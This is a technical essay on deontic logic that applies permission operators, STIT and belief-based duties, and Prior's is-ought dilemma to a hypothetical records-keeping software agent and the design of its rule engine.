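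Shi's example is a factory on a river. A second factory upstream may dump up to 60 grams of a pollutant a day, and more than 100 grams from both together will kill the fish. If the first factory dumps 40 grams or less, the fish will survive whatever the other factory does. If it dumps between 40 and 100 grams, they may survive, depending on how much the other factory dumps. A regulation that lets the first factory dump any amount "as long as the fish is not killed" could therefore be read as permitting up to 40 grams or up to 100.

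Combining ensuring and admitting with two kinds of permission gives four operators:

| Operator | Meaning | In the factory example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong permission to ensure (SE) | Every action that ensures φ is permitted | The factory may dump any amount up to 40 grams |
| Strong permission to admit (SA) | Every action that admits of φ is permitted | The factory may dump any amount up to 100 grams |
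| Weak permission to ensure (WE) | Some permitted action ensures φ | A contract requires at least 30 grams, and 35 is safe |
| Weak permission to admit (WA) | Some permitted action admits of φ | A contract requires at least 50 grams, so survival depends on the other factory |

"Weak" here means that at least one suitable action is permitted, which is more specific than the absence of a prohibition. Shi proves that none of the four operators is definable from the other three, so a language without one of them cannot state the corresponding permission. Checking a formula against a finite model takes time proportional to the formula's size times the model's size.

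The strong operators only grant permissions. SE does not by itself forbid the factory from dumping 50 grams, since other actions may be permitted too. It sets a limit of 40 grams only under default-deny and if no other rule permits more.

Suppose the records agent may archive files in a private vault or in a shared folder that another agent can publish. Archiving in the vault ensures k, but archiving in the folder only admits of k, since the other agent could publish the record. A company that says "archive wherever you like, as long as the record stays inside" presumably has the vault in mind, but SA would permit the folder as well. SE also permits too much if the designer applies it to k alone. Editing a record in the vault ensures k, so SE would permit an edit that the company never considered. The designer therefore has to specify a narrower outcome, such as "the record is in the archive,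 unchanged and inside the company". WE is useful for testing the finished rulebook, because if it fails for k, no action the agent may take ensures that the record stays inside, and the outcome depends on somebody else.

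## Tying duties to the agent's choices, beliefs and time

The difference between ensuring an outcome and leaving it possible matters for duties as well as permissions. In SDL, Ok means that the record stays inside the company in every ideal world. The records agent doesn't appear in the formula, which would be equally true if keeping records in were the network team's job. In *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2020), van Berkel and Lyon point out that a lunar eclipse can be possible without being something an agent ought to bring about. They distinguish "it ought to be the case for the agent that φ" from the stronger "the agent ought to see to it that φ". A specification for an agent needs duties of the stronger kind, because the agent has to turn each duty into a choice among its own actions, and because someone has to establish after a failure whether the agent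 could have prevented it.

### Duties attached to choices

STIT logic (short for "seeing to it that") represents time as a tree that branches towards the future. A history is a complete path through the tree, and a moment is a point where paths may divide. At each moment, an agent's choices sort the histories still open into groups. By choosing, the agent rules out every group but one, though it may not control which history in that group comes about. The agent sees to it that φ if φ is true in every history of the group it has chosen. When several agents choose at once, every combination of their choices must be possible.

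John Horty built an account of duty on this basis. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, define it as follows:

- Each history has a numerical value.
- One choice dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the other agents do, and the reverse does not hold.
- The agent ought to see to it that φ if φ is true in every history of every undominated choice.

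The records agent's choice between archiving in the private vault and in the shared folder shows how this works.

| Choice | Other agent publishes the folder | Other agent leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Vault | Record in, value 10 | Record in, value 10 |
| Folder | Record out, value 0 | Record in, value 10 |

Choosing the vault dominates choosing the folder, so the agent ought to see to it that the record stays inside and that it is in the vault. A logic of ideal outcomes implies only that the record ought to be inside, because it is inside in all three of the best histories but in the folder in one of them.

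The two kinds of duty can also differ in a way that harms the company. Suppose the company raises the value in the bottom right cell from 10 to 12 because auditors find the folder convenient. Ideally the record now goes into the folder. But neither choice dominates the other, so the agent's only duties are those that both choices fulfil, such as archiving the record somewhere. The small bonus for convenience has removed its duty to see to it that the record stays inside.

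After an irreversible leak, every remaining history contains the leak, so the keep-in duty lapses. If the company values histories with a notice more than those without one, the agent ought to send a notice. To log the breach, the engine must evaluate the duty at the earlier moment, when the agent could still have chosen the vault. Horty's account fails the Ross test because any choice that guarantees m also guarantees m ∨ d.

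### What "can" means in "ought implies can"

On Horty's account, an agent with finitely many choices always has one that fulfils all its duties. This is a version of the principle that ought implies can, usually credited to Kant. Van Berkel and Lyon distinguish ten versions, which differ in what must be true before φ can be obligatory for an agent. The last two columns apply each version to the keep-in rule, first when the agent is choosing between the vault and the folder, and then after an irreversible leak.

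| Version | Requirement | Before archiving | After the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | ¬φ is not obligatory too | Stands | Stands |
| Actual possibility | φ can still come true | Stands | Lapses |
| Ability | Some choice guarantees φ | Stands | Lapses |
| Violability | φ can still be false | Stands | Stands |
| Refrainability | The agent can choose not to guarantee φ | Stands | Stands |
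| Opportunity | φ can still be true or false | Stands | Lapses |
| Ability and opportunity | Some choice guarantees φ, and φ can still be false | Stands | Lapses |
| Control | One choice guarantees φ and another guarantees ¬φ | Lapses | Lapses |
| Normative possibility | φ ought to be possible | Stands | Stands |
| Normative ability | It ought to be that some choice guarantees φ | Stands | Stands, if the ideal worlds offer the vault |

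Control is too strong for the records agent. Choosing the folder risks a leak but doesn't guarantee one, so under Control the agent would have no duty to keep the record in, merely because it cannot guarantee a leak. Violability is useful because it excludes the empty duties that necessitation creates in SDL. Ability, the version that traditional deontic STIT implies, suits a planner, which should not attempt the impossible. An audit log needs a weaker version, because under Ability a duty disappears when the agent can no longer fulfil it. Van Berkel and Lyon don't recommend any of the ten versions. By contraposition, several of them derive the absence of a duty from a fact about what the agent cannot do, which is already a step from facts to norms.

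### Duties when the agent lacks information

An agent may be able to fulfil a duty without knowing which of its choices would do so. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) discusses three puzzles that Horty devised about this. In each, one agent places a coin heads up or tails up and hides it, and another can bet on heads, bet on tails or refrain. A correct bet wins €10 and a wrong one wins nothing. The puzzles differ only in how much the second agent gets for refraining.

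Horty's original duties are objective, because they depend on how the coin actually lies. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen add subjective duties, which compare choices across all the situations the agent cannot tell apart. A choice is subjectively better than another only if it is at least as good in every such situation and better in at least one.

| Refraining pays | Objective duties | Subjective duties |
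|---|---|---|
| €5 | The agent knows that it ought to gamble | None for or against gambling |
| €10 | The agent does not know that it ought to refrain | To refrain, and the agent knows this |
| Nothing | The agent knows that it ought to win, but not how | To gamble, but not to win |

The records agent faces the first puzzle when it suspects a leak. It can send a notice, assure the customer that nothing has happened, or check the logs first. If the right message is worth 10, the wrong one 0 and checking 5, then sending the right message is objectively best, whether or not there was a leak. If the agent's duty is to do what is objectively best, it would know that it ought not to check the logs, even without knowing which message is right. Subjective duties avoid this absurd result, but they still don't require the agent to check.

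Horty's own solution sorts actions into types, such as "bet on heads", whose results vary with the situation. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen object that this solution prevents agents from knowing which action they are performing, and that no finite set of axioms can capture one of its conditions.

The lack of a subjective duty matters more in the Miners' Puzzle. Ten miners are in shaft A or shaft B, nobody knows which, and floodwater is rising. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. All ten miners live if the rescuers block the right shaft, all ten die if they block the wrong one, and one dies if they block neither. It seems that if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if the miners are in B, they ought to block B. Reasoning by cases then gives a duty to block A or a duty to block B, although the sensible course is to block neither.

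*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) solves the puzzle with Deontic Action Model Logic. For each available action, the logic keeps the worlds compatible with that action and averages the values of those the agent considers possible, treating them as equally likely. The agent ought to perform an action, given φ, if the action is possible, φ holds after it, and no alternative has a higher average.

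| Action | Saved if the miners are in A | Saved if they are in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | (10 + 0) / 2 = 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | (0 + 10) / 2 = 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | (9 + 9) / 2 = 9 |

The rescuers therefore ought to block neither shaft. Subjective dominance does not determine what they ought to do, because no option is at least as good as another in both possible cases.

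The logic can also derive a duty to share information. In another of Cignarale's examples, Alice must choose a drug for a patient. One drug works almost every time, but not at all if the patient has a certain allergy. The other works 40 per cent of the time, with or without the allergy. Alice doesn't know whether the patient is allergic, so the first drug averages 50 for her and the second 40, and she ought to give the first. Her colleague Bethany knows the patient has the allergy. If she tells Alice, the averages become 0 and 40 and Alice ought to give the second drug, so Bethany ought to tell her. The same reasoning applies to a monitoring agent that has seen a leak when the records agent has not.

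This logic's axiom for negated conditions is wrong as printed and should be corrected before anyone implements the logic. It makes an action obligatory given ¬φ whenever the action is possible and is not obligatory given φ. Blocking shaft A is not obligatory given a contradiction, so the axiom makes it obligatory given a tautology, contrary to the table. Requiring the action to have the highest average as well would fix the axiom.

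Another limitation is the assumption of equal likelihoods, and Cignarale leaves probabilities to future work. If the rescuers were 95 per cent sure that the miners were in A, blocking it would save 9.5 miners on average, more than the nine saved by blocking neither shaft. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's 2021 logic includes probabilities and adds a doxastic, or belief-based, duty to the objective and subjective ones. This is a duty to bring about whatever follows from every action with the highest expected value. An agent believes something if it assigns it probability 1, but it can revise that belief on learning something to which it had assigned probability 0.

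The main example is an anaesthetist whose patient has just eaten. The drug is deadly unless the patient has fasted for eight hours, but a mistake in the chart leads her to believe that he has. She gives the drug and the patient dies. Objectively she ought not to have given it, but she was justified in thinking that she ought to. An investigator who separates the two duties can trace the failure to the chart rather than to her decision. Doing the same for a software agent requires a record of what it believed when it acted.

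Expected value also settles the choice between the folder and the vault, but sometimes in a way the designer wouldn't want. With the auditors' bonus, the folder is worth 12 if the other agent leaves it alone. If the chance of publication is p, the folder's expected value is 12(1 − p), and the vault's is 10. When p is below one in six, the agent therefore has a duty to risk a leak for the auditors' convenience. To prevent this, the designer has to make the value of a leak so low that no convenience could outweigh it, or keep the rule outside the calculation as a fixed constraint.

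### Norms that depend on beliefs

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (October 2026) keeps the rules explicit instead of replacing them with values. The designer writes conditional norms such as O(b|¬k), and Ob follows when ¬k is true. The content of a norm must be a single letter or another norm, so O(m ∨ d) and O(k ∧ b) can't be stated, as in defeasible deontic logic. The logic therefore passes the Ross and oddity tests. Ob and Fb can both hold without contradiction, and no unrelated duty follows from them.

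A conditional norm can also be in force in some states but not in others. If q means "the customer lives in a certain country", the designer can write q → O(b|¬k) to apply the notice rule only there. Åqvist's ranking logics and input/output logic had no effective way to express this. But the language has no explicit permissions, so the court-order rule has to be written as an exception in the keep-in rule's condition.

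The exception is easier to use when conditions refer to beliefs. If Bc means "the agent believes that there is a court order", the keep-in rule becomes O(k|¬Bc). Agents in this logic always know what they believe, so the agent can derive its duty without first ruling out a court order.

The wording of a belief condition determines what an uncertain agent does. In the paper's example, an autonomous car ought to move right for an emergency vehicle but must not move right if a cyclist is there. If the ban applies only when the car believes a cyclist is there, it doesn't cover a car with no belief either way. Applying the ban whenever the car considers a cyclist possible would cover that case. Similarly, if the notice rule applies only when the agent believes the record has leaked, an uncertain agent stays silent, but applying the rule whenever the agent considers a leak possible produces false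 alarms.

When an agent can't satisfy every norm, it chooses the decision with the lowest total weight of violations in the worst case its beliefs allow. Suppose the duty to make way has weight 1, the ban has weight 2, and the car doesn't know whether a cyclist is there. Staying put violates the duty, for a total of 1. Moving right violates the ban if a cyclist is there, for a worst-case total of 2, so the car stays. If there is in fact no cyclist, moving right would have violated neither norm, and the car's choice was objectively wrong.

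The worst-case rule is more cautious than averaging. If blocking neither shaft saved only four miners, averaging would favour blocking one, which would save five on average, while a worst-case rule would still favour blocking neither, which would certainly save four. But because the weights add up, enough minor violations can outweigh a serious one, and the designer has to choose the weights with this in mind.

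Rewriting the norms in terms of the car's beliefs removes the disagreement between the subjective and objective results. The duty to make way applies only if the car believes that an emergency vehicle is coming and has ruled out a cyclist, so an uncertain car that stays put violates no norm. The paper proves that the best decision is the same from both points of view if the agent's beliefs determine which norms apply and its beliefs about the fixed facts are true.

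This result is weaker than it looks, because an agent can meet both conditions by having few beliefs. A records agent that never opens the logs never believes that a record has leaked, so it complies with a rule to send notices when it believes there is a leak. The language can express a duty to act but not a duty to hold a particular belief, so the designer should add a rule requiring the agent to check the logs.

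### Duties that begin and end

The rules so far determine which duties hold at a given moment. An agent that acts for months also needs to update its list of duties after each action. Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, model these updates in the situation calculus, a language that represents each situation by the sequence of actions leading to it. A long-standing difficulty in this language is the frame problem, which is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unaffected fact. For duties, Kalala and colleagues distinguish actions that create a duty from those that end one and those that do neither.

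In their example, an agent walks to a locked door, which changes none of its duties. When it unlocks the door, it acquires a duty to lock it again. Locking the door ends that duty and creates another, to notify the manager, which lasts until the agent does so. Their correctness theorem has three clauses:

- After an action that creates a duty, the duty holds.
- A duty ends when an action makes its content true.
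- Otherwise the duty persists.

They give a proof only for the second clause. The breach notice fits this pattern, since a leak creates the duty, archiving other files leaves it in place and sending the notice ends it. The keep-in rule does not fit, because its content is true whenever the record is inside. By the second clause, the first action that left the record inside would end the duty to keep it there. The method therefore suits one-off duties but not standing ones. The theorem also has no clause for deadlines, so unless the designer adds a time limit, a notice that the agent never sends stays due forever without becoming a violation.

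### What each addition costs

STIT requires a value for every history, and the number of histories grows quickly as agents and choices are added. Since every combination of choices must be possible, ten agents with two choices each produce at least 1,024 histories at a single moment. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen report that their 2021 logic is decidable, so a program can always determine whether a formula is valid, but it may take impractically long.

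Deontic Action Model Logic has a complete set of axioms, which Cignarale obtains by translating duties into a logic without deontic operators. But the number of action sequences to compare multiplies with each step planned ahead, so ten successive choices between two actions give 1,024 sequences. The situation calculus is mostly first-order, and no program can settle every question in first-order logic. Kalala and colleagues reduce questions about later situations to questions about the initial one, which helps most when the initial facts are simple.

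Reasoning in the 2026 doxastic logic takes much less computation. Without beliefs, checking whether a set of formulas is consistent is NP-complete, as in propositional logic. With beliefs, the paper conjectures that the problem is PSPACE-complete. When the agent's beliefs determine which norms apply, the agent can find the best decision with a weighted MaxSAT solver, a program that satisfies all the fixed constraints and minimizes the total weight of the others it breaks. The paper's translation into MaxSAT has not yet been implemented or tested.

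Belief conditions and the rule about checking the logs are worth adding to the records agent's rulebook. STIT takes too much computation to run before every action, but the designer could use it once, before deployment, to check whether the agent can guarantee that a record stays inside when other agents can publish its folders.

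## How factual premises yield normative conclusions, and when this harms an agent

A rule that makes the records agent check its logs gives it more facts to reason from, and disjunction introduction lets it derive sentences that mix facts with duties from each one. From f, "the log is full", the engine can infer f ∨ O¬k, "the log is full or the agent must let the record out". Prior's dilemma concerns whether such inferences refute Hume's thesis, but a designer also needs to know when an agent might act on one.

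### Prior's dilemma

Prior defended Hume's thesis in a book of 1949 and recanted in 1960, as Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, recounts. His best-known example starts from the premise that tea-drinking is common in England and concludes that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. For the records agent, the dilemma uses two inferences:

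- Disjunction introduction: f; therefore f ∨ O¬k.
- Disjunctive syllogism: f ∨ O¬k and ¬f; therefore O¬k.

Both inferences are valid in propositional logic. Nobody disputes that f and ¬f are factual and O¬k is normative, so the remaining question is whether the mixed sentence f ∨ O¬k is factual or normative. If it is normative, disjunction introduction derives a norm from a factual premise. If it is factual, disjunctive syllogism derives a duty to let the record out from two factual premises.

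Brown (2015) shows in *Two Versions of Hume's Law* that the dilemma arises whenever there is at least one normative sentence and at least one factual sentence whose negation is also factual. Anyone who sorts every sentence into one class or the other can avoid it only by saying that no sentence is normative, or that sentences such as "the log is full" and "the log is not full" are not both factual.

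One reply puts mixed sentences in a class of their own, so that neither inference goes from the purely factual to the purely normative. Greg Restall and Gillian Russell gave this reply in 2010, but Russell later accepted an objection to it in *How to Prove Hume's Law*. Anyone who wants to derive O¬k from ¬f has to add something normative, and ¬f → O¬k is the sort of premise they would add. But that premise is equivalent to f ∨ O¬k, so it counts as mixed rather than normative. The company's notice rule has the same form when the designer writes it as ¬k → Ob, so a principle that does not cover mixed sentences leaves out some of the agent's real rules.

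Brown's solution is to classify the premises together. He compares the sentences "You are either a genius or an idiot" and "You are no genius". Neither is offensive by itself, but together they imply that you are an idiot. Similarly, neither f ∨ O¬k nor ¬f is normative by itself, but their conjunction is, because it implies O¬k. On this classification, neither of Prior's inferences derives a normative conclusion from purely factual premises. A drawback is that the notice rule, written as ¬k → Ob, isn't normative by itself, since the fact k implies it. If a designer's filter inspects sentences one at a time, it can admit two that seem harmless but together give the agent a new duty.

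A third classification, by the philosopher Toomas Karmo, depends on the circumstances. Maitzen (1998), in *Closing the 'Is-Ought' Gap*, reports that Karmo calls a sentence ethical in a given world if its truth there varies with the ethical standard. While the log is full, f ∨ O¬k is true under every standard, so it isn't ethical. Once someone empties the log, the same sentence becomes ethical, because its truth now depends on whether the record ought to go out. Karmo concludes that no sound argument, meaning a valid one with true premises, leads from non-ethical premises to an ethical conclusion.

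Maitzen disagrees and offers a counterexample. His first premise is that some ethical sentences are true. His second is that either no ethical sentence is true or torturing babies just for fun is wrong. He concludes that torturing babies just for fun is wrong, and he argues that neither premise is ethical. But someone who accepts the first premise seems to have no reason to accept the second except that they already believe the conclusion. So even if Maitzen is right that neither premise is ethical, an agent could hardly discover a duty this way.

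### Other routes from facts to norms

Prior's is one of several routes. The table gives a version of each for the records agent.

| Route | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Disjunction introduction | f | f ∨ O¬k |
| The same inference, written as a conditional | f | ¬f → O¬k |
| Classifying a new case | Backup copies are customer records | If customer records ought to stay inside, backup copies ought to stay inside |
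| Contradictory facts | f and ¬f | O¬k, and every other duty |
| Theorems of SDL | Any fact | O(f ∨ ¬f), and Pk ∨ P¬k |
| Contraposed "ought implies can" | The record can no longer be inside | ¬Ok |
| A trusted source | Everything the compliance feed reports is true, and it reports that the record ought to go out | O¬k |

The conditional form is the easiest to mistake for a rule. "If the log is not full, the agent must let the record out" reads like a manager's instruction, but it follows from the fact alone that the log is full.

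The agent needs to be able to classify new cases by inference. In Prior's version, the fact that undertakers are church officers implies that if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be reverent. This conclusion imposes no duty until someone supplies the general rule that church officers ought to be reverent. A records agent that couldn't reason this way would have to wait for a separate rule about backup copies.

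Theorems need no premises, so they follow from any fact. Russell does not count them as normative, since no change in the norms could make them false. That seems right for the empty duty O(f ∨ ¬f). Pigden is more concerned about Pk ∨ P¬k, an axiom of von Wright's 1951 system. It rules out tragic situations in which every option is wrong, and he thinks its effects on conduct would be "subtle but real". The axiom is equivalent to D, so a designer who adopts D makes a decision about norms before the company issues any.

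George Mavrodes published the contraposed form of "ought implies can" as a counterexample in 1964. With ◇ for "it is possible that", it reads:

- ¬◇k; therefore ¬Ok.

This is why the keep-in duty lapsed after an irreversible leak under the actual-possibility version of the principle. Russell shows that this inference belongs to a family of eight related principles, which she expects to stand or fall together. One of them says that whatever is permitted is possible, and it has a worse consequence for the agent:

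1. Pk → ◇k, by this principle.
2. ¬◇k → ¬Pk, from line 1 by contraposition.
3. ¬◇k → O¬k, since ¬Pk is equivalent to O¬k.

Because the leak can't be undone, it follows that the record ought to be leaked. An engine that compares duties with facts after the leak would then classify the agent as fully compliant.

These conclusions are about k itself, not an arbitrary sentence added with "or". The remedy is to list the bridge principle among the premises, where the company can reject it or restrict it to what was possible when the agent made its choice. Pigden argues against treating the principle as a law of logic, citing Martin Luther, who held that God's foreknowledge makes every human act necessary and that some of those acts are forbidden. Luther's view implies that people have duties they cannot fulfil. It may be mistaken, but it isn't contradictory.

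The principle also allows inferences from obligations to facts. The engine could conclude from Ok, without checking any log, that the record can still be kept inside. Pigden, in *Ought-Implies-Can*, finds a related tension in the work of the moral philosopher R. M. Hare, who held that commands yield no new factual conclusions but also believed that ought implies can.

The trusted-source route comes from an example of Karmo's, which argues that if everything Alfie says is true, and Alfie says that everyone ought to be sincere, then everyone ought to be sincere. Karmo counts the first premise as ethical if Alfie has made any ethical assertions. Likewise, whether a company adopts a norm by accepting "everything the compliance feed reports is true" depends on what the feed sends, not just on the wording. This route gives the agent a plain duty with no "or" attached, so the designer should limit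 the agent's trust to the feed's factual reports and let the feed issue duties only if the company has given it that authority.

Definitions can also contain norms. Singer (2015), in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*, discusses an invented verb, "to flurg", which means to do something that one ought not do in front of children. The fact that Lauren is in front of children then entails that she ought not flurg. Similarly, if a company glossary defines "mishandle" as "treat a record as one ought not to", it follows that an agent ought not mishandle records, but the agent would not learn from the definition which acts to avoid.

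### Facts that are fixed and consistent

Let A contain the agent's facts and rules, and let Cn(A) contain everything that follows from them. Closing a set under consequence a second time adds nothing:

- Cn(Cn(A)) = Cn(A).

Inserting the steps that led to a stored conclusion turns any proof that uses it into a proof from A, so storing conclusions does not let the engine derive anything new. Suppose that A contains f and the engine stores f ∨ O¬k. To get O¬k by disjunctive syllogism, the engine would need ¬f, which cannot follow from A if A is consistent.

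Prior thought that a duty of this kind was not one "that we need ever be practically anxious about" (quoted by Singer). J. M. Shorter similarly said in 1961 that Prior's examples were useless to anyone deciding what to do. For an agent, this holds as long as its premises don't change or contradict each other. Forbidding disjunction introduction would then not remove any duties from its list.

Russell proves a general limit on inferring normative conclusions from factual premises, with an exception for cases where the facts make the conclusion true whatever the norms are. *A neglected reply to Prior's dilemma* (Beall, 2011) instead uses a logic in which disjunction introduction, the rule that infers "A or B" from "A", fails. The agent's practical problems can be fixed without giving up this rule.

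### A conclusion that outlives its fact

Suppose the log is full on Monday. A planning program queries the engine on whether the agent must delete the closed record if the log is not full (¬f → Od). The engine derives this conditional from f, returns true, and saves the result to avoid repeating the work. On Tuesday an administrator empties the log. The engine replaces f with ¬f but keeps the saved conditional, so it now derives Od. The agent then deletes a record that the company had only permitted it to delete.

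If the saved sentence contained O¬k instead of Od, it would produce a duty to let the record out. That duty looks more dangerous than the duty to delete, but a consistency check would catch it because it conflicts with the keep-in rule. The check would miss the duty to delete because none of the six rules forbids deleting a closed record.

The log also doesn't determine the content of the duty. Pigden, in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law*, notes that Prior's premise about tea also yields a disjunction ending in "or all New Zealanders ought not to be shot". Similarly, f yields both f ∨ Od and f ∨ O¬d, so the agent's action on Tuesday depends on which query the planner happened to run on Monday.

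An engine that had stored every consequence of f could not retract f by deleting f alone, because its store would still contain f ∨ d and f ∨ ¬d, which together entail f. Adding ¬f would then produce a contradiction.

Time indices solve the problem when the world has changed. If f₁ means "the log is full on Monday" and f₂ means "the log is full on Tuesday", the saved sentence is f₁ ∨ Od. Tuesday's reading is ¬f₂, so the agent can't use it to derive Od by disjunctive syllogism, which would require ¬f₁. The mixed sentence can stay in the store without causing harm. It is still true, because emptying the log on Tuesday doesn't change the fact that it was full on Monday.

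Indices don't help if f₁ was false from the start. If the sensor was faulty and the log had room all along, the engine receives ¬f₁ and derives Od from the saved sentence after all. It then has to withdraw every conclusion that rested on f₁ and has no other support. It can do this if it saves each conclusion with the premises used to derive it, a method computer scientists call truth maintenance.

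The engine has to track what supports each mixed sentence rather than delete every one that mentions the log, because the company may have issued a rule with the same content. Singer makes the same point about Prior's example. If anyone who does what is not common in England ought to be shot, and all New Zealanders drink tea, then either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The disjunction rests on a norm that is deplorable but real. If the company orders the agent to delete closed records whenever the log has room, ¬f₁ → Od has support independent of f₁, and the agent should still act on it after the correction.

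The agent needs both remedies. Suppose a record leaks on Monday and the agent recovers it on Tuesday, before sending a breach notice. An engine without time indices would replace ¬k with k and withdraw Ob, the duty to send the notice, because it depended on ¬k. The customer would then never hear of the leak. With indices, Monday's ¬k₁ stays true and still supports the duty, provided the notice rule covers past leaks. But if Monday's report of a leak was mistaken, the engine should withdraw both ¬k₁ and the duty.

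For a rulebook as small as the records agent's, it is simplest to store only dated facts and the company's own rules, and to derive everything else again for each decision. Saving conclusions, with a record of what supports them, is worthwhile only if deriving them each time takes too long.

### Two sensors that disagree

Time indices are no help if two sensors disagree about the log at the same moment. The engine can then use both of Prior's inferences in a single proof:

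1. f, from one sensor.
2. f ∨ O¬k, from line 1 by disjunction introduction.
3. ¬f, from the other sensor.
4. O¬k, from lines 2 and 3 by disjunctive syllogism.

Any sentence can replace O¬k, so the agent acquires every duty, including duties unrelated to the log and conflicting duties to delete the record and not to delete it.

One remedy is to store the fact that a sensor reported something, instead of storing what it reported as a fact. "One sensor reports f" and "the other sensor reports ¬f" are consistent with each other, and the only conclusions about duties that follow from them are harmless mixed sentences and theorems. The engine accepts f only by applying a further rule, such as one that accepts f when both sensors agree or when the disputed sensor has passed a recent test.

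If contradictory facts have already entered the store, the engine can treat them the way skeptical constrained output treats norms, keeping only the conclusions that follow from every largest consistent subset. Suppose the facts are f, ¬f and k. The two largest consistent subsets are {f, k} and {¬f, k}. Combined with the company's rules, each yields the duties to keep the record in and to send the monthly report. The engine doesn't keep f ∨ O¬k, because it follows only from the subset containing f, and O¬k follows from neither subset. Disjunction introduction still applies to every conclusion the engine accepts.

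This caution can make the agent miss a real duty. If the company adds a rule that the agent must alert an operator when the log is full, only one of the subsets produces that duty, so the engine drops it. The designer should therefore make a disagreement between sensors itself a reason for an alert. The number of subsets also doubles with each independent disagreement, so twenty disagreements would give the engine more than a million subsets to examine.

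An agent can also tolerate inconsistency by using a logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Some of these logics keep disjunction introduction but give up disjunctive syllogism, which the agent may need for other reasoning.

### An auditor who counts every O

Even if the agent's facts are consistent and current, an auditor may go wrong if she exports everything the engine has derived and counts each sentence containing O as a duty. The fact f alone supports f ∨ O¬k, f ∨ Ok, f ∨ Od and any other disjunction of this form that the engine has derived. She might then report that the agent had duties both to withhold the record and to release it, and that it must have breached one of them.

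A sentence's vocabulary doesn't determine whether it makes a moral claim. Brown observes that "Either lying is wrong or lying is not wrong" contains a moral word but makes no moral claim. Pigden's *Substance, Content, Taxonomy and Consequence* describes conclusions like Prior's as moral in form but, in the context of the inference, not in substance.

Counting only sentences of the form Oq would be too strict, because the auditor would miss the notice rule itself, ¬k → Ob. She would also miss a sentence such as Ob ∨ Om, which can impose a constraint without specifying which of the two duties holds. Singer makes this objection to restricting Hume's thesis to simple conclusions, with the example "Either Jane ought to eat tomato soup, or Ange ought to buy garlic bread".

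Pigden's 1989 paper gives a better test. An expression in the conclusion of a valid inference is vacuous if replacing it throughout the conclusion with any other expression of the same grammatical type leaves the inference valid. Given f, f ∨ O¬k follows, and the disjunction still follows if we replace O¬k with "all New Zealanders are hedgehogs". The auditor should therefore not count f ∨ O¬k as a duty in this case. If the premise is instead a company rule, ¬f → O¬k, the same replacement makes the inference invalid, because the rule does not mention hedgehogs. In that case, f ∨ O¬k states a real conditional duty.

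The result depends on the premises, so the engine's log has to record them beside every conclusion. The auditor can set aside theorems such as O(f ∨ ¬f), since the engine would derive them even from an empty rulebook. She should look more closely at ¬Ok when the engine has derived it from the impossibility of k, because it means the agent has been released from a particular duty. The log should show that this release depends on the principle that ought implies can.

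## Proofs that no substantive duty follows from facts alone

The auditor's vacuity test checks one inference at a time, but several philosophers have proved general theorems about inferences from facts to duties. If these theorems apply to the agent's logic, the designer can leave disjunction introduction in the engine, because consistent facts alone will never produce a specific duty. Charles Pigden and Gerhard Schurz prove theirs by keeping the facts fixed and replacing the content of the supposed duty, while Greg Restall, Gillian Russell and Daniel Singer do so by changing which norms hold under the same facts.

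### Replacing the content of a duty

In a 1989 paper, Pigden treats Hume's thesis as one case of a general fact about logic that he calls conservativeness, which is that a valid argument's conclusion contains nothing substantial that its premises lack. As Russell states Pigden's theorem, a predicate or propositional letter that is missing from the premises can occur only vacuously in a valid conclusion. The theorem applies to "hedgehog" just as it does to "ought", so it can be stated without a list of normative words.

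The main step is substitution. An argument's validity does not depend on what its non-logical expressions mean, so replacing one of them throughout a valid argument leaves it valid. If the expression occurs only in the conclusion, the premises do not change. The duty in f ∨ O¬k is therefore vacuous when f is the premise, as in the auditor's test.

The proof requires "ought" to be a non-logical expression like "hedgehog", but in SDL O is a logical constant with its own axioms. Om → Pm follows from any fact because it is an instance of axiom D. Replacing P with F gives Om → Fm, which does not follow, so P is not vacuous. Pigden therefore has to deny that deontic logic is genuine logic, and does so willingly in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law*, calling many of deontic logic's leading principles false. His theorem applies to an engine that treats "obligatory" as a predicate with no axioms of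 its own, but not to one that reasons in SDL.

Substitution also cannot rule out an inference from k to Ok, because k occurs in the premise as well, and replacing it throughout would change the premise.

Schurz's theorem, from work published in 1991 and 1997, deals with both problems. He accepts O as a logical constant and sorts sentences by their form into factual, deontic and mixed ones, calling the first two "purely descriptive" and "purely normative". According to the theorem, if a purely normative or mixed conclusion follows from purely descriptive premises, it still follows when the letters or predicates under O are replaced with any others. Schurz calls such a conclusion O-irrelevant. For example, f yields f ∨ O¬k, but also f ∨ Ok and f ∨ Od. Only what stands under O is replaced, even if the same letter also occurs in the premises.

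The theorem covers a broad class of logics that combine obligation with necessity and possibility, provided that identity is not a logical constant. Such a logic has the replacement property exactly when one can axiomatise it without a bridge principle. Schurz defines a bridge principle as an axiom schema in which some letter occurs both under an O and outside every O, as p does in Op → ◇p.

One direction of this equivalence has a short proof. If the replacement property holds, it applies to every theorem of the logic, because a theorem follows from no premises. Replacing the letters under O in any theorem with new letters therefore gives another theorem. No letter in the new theorem occurs both under O and outside it, and the original theorem is a special case of the new one. Theorems of this kind are thus enough to serve as axioms, so the logic needs no bridge principle.

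Proving the other direction requires a special model, which Schurz calls an is-ought separated double in an erratum to the 1991 paper. The model joins the original set of worlds to a copy of it. Roughly, sentences outside O get their truth values from the original worlds, and sentences under O get theirs from the copy. One can then change what is obligatory without changing any fact, and if the logic has no bridge principle, no axiom rules this out.

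In SDL, this settles whether k can yield Ok, which substitution left open. If it did, k would also yield O(k ∧ ¬k). SDL proves that no contradiction is obligatory, so k would be inconsistent. The same argument works for any q that is not a tautology, since some replacement of its letters turns it into a contradiction. Consistent facts therefore yield Oq in SDL only if q is a tautology.

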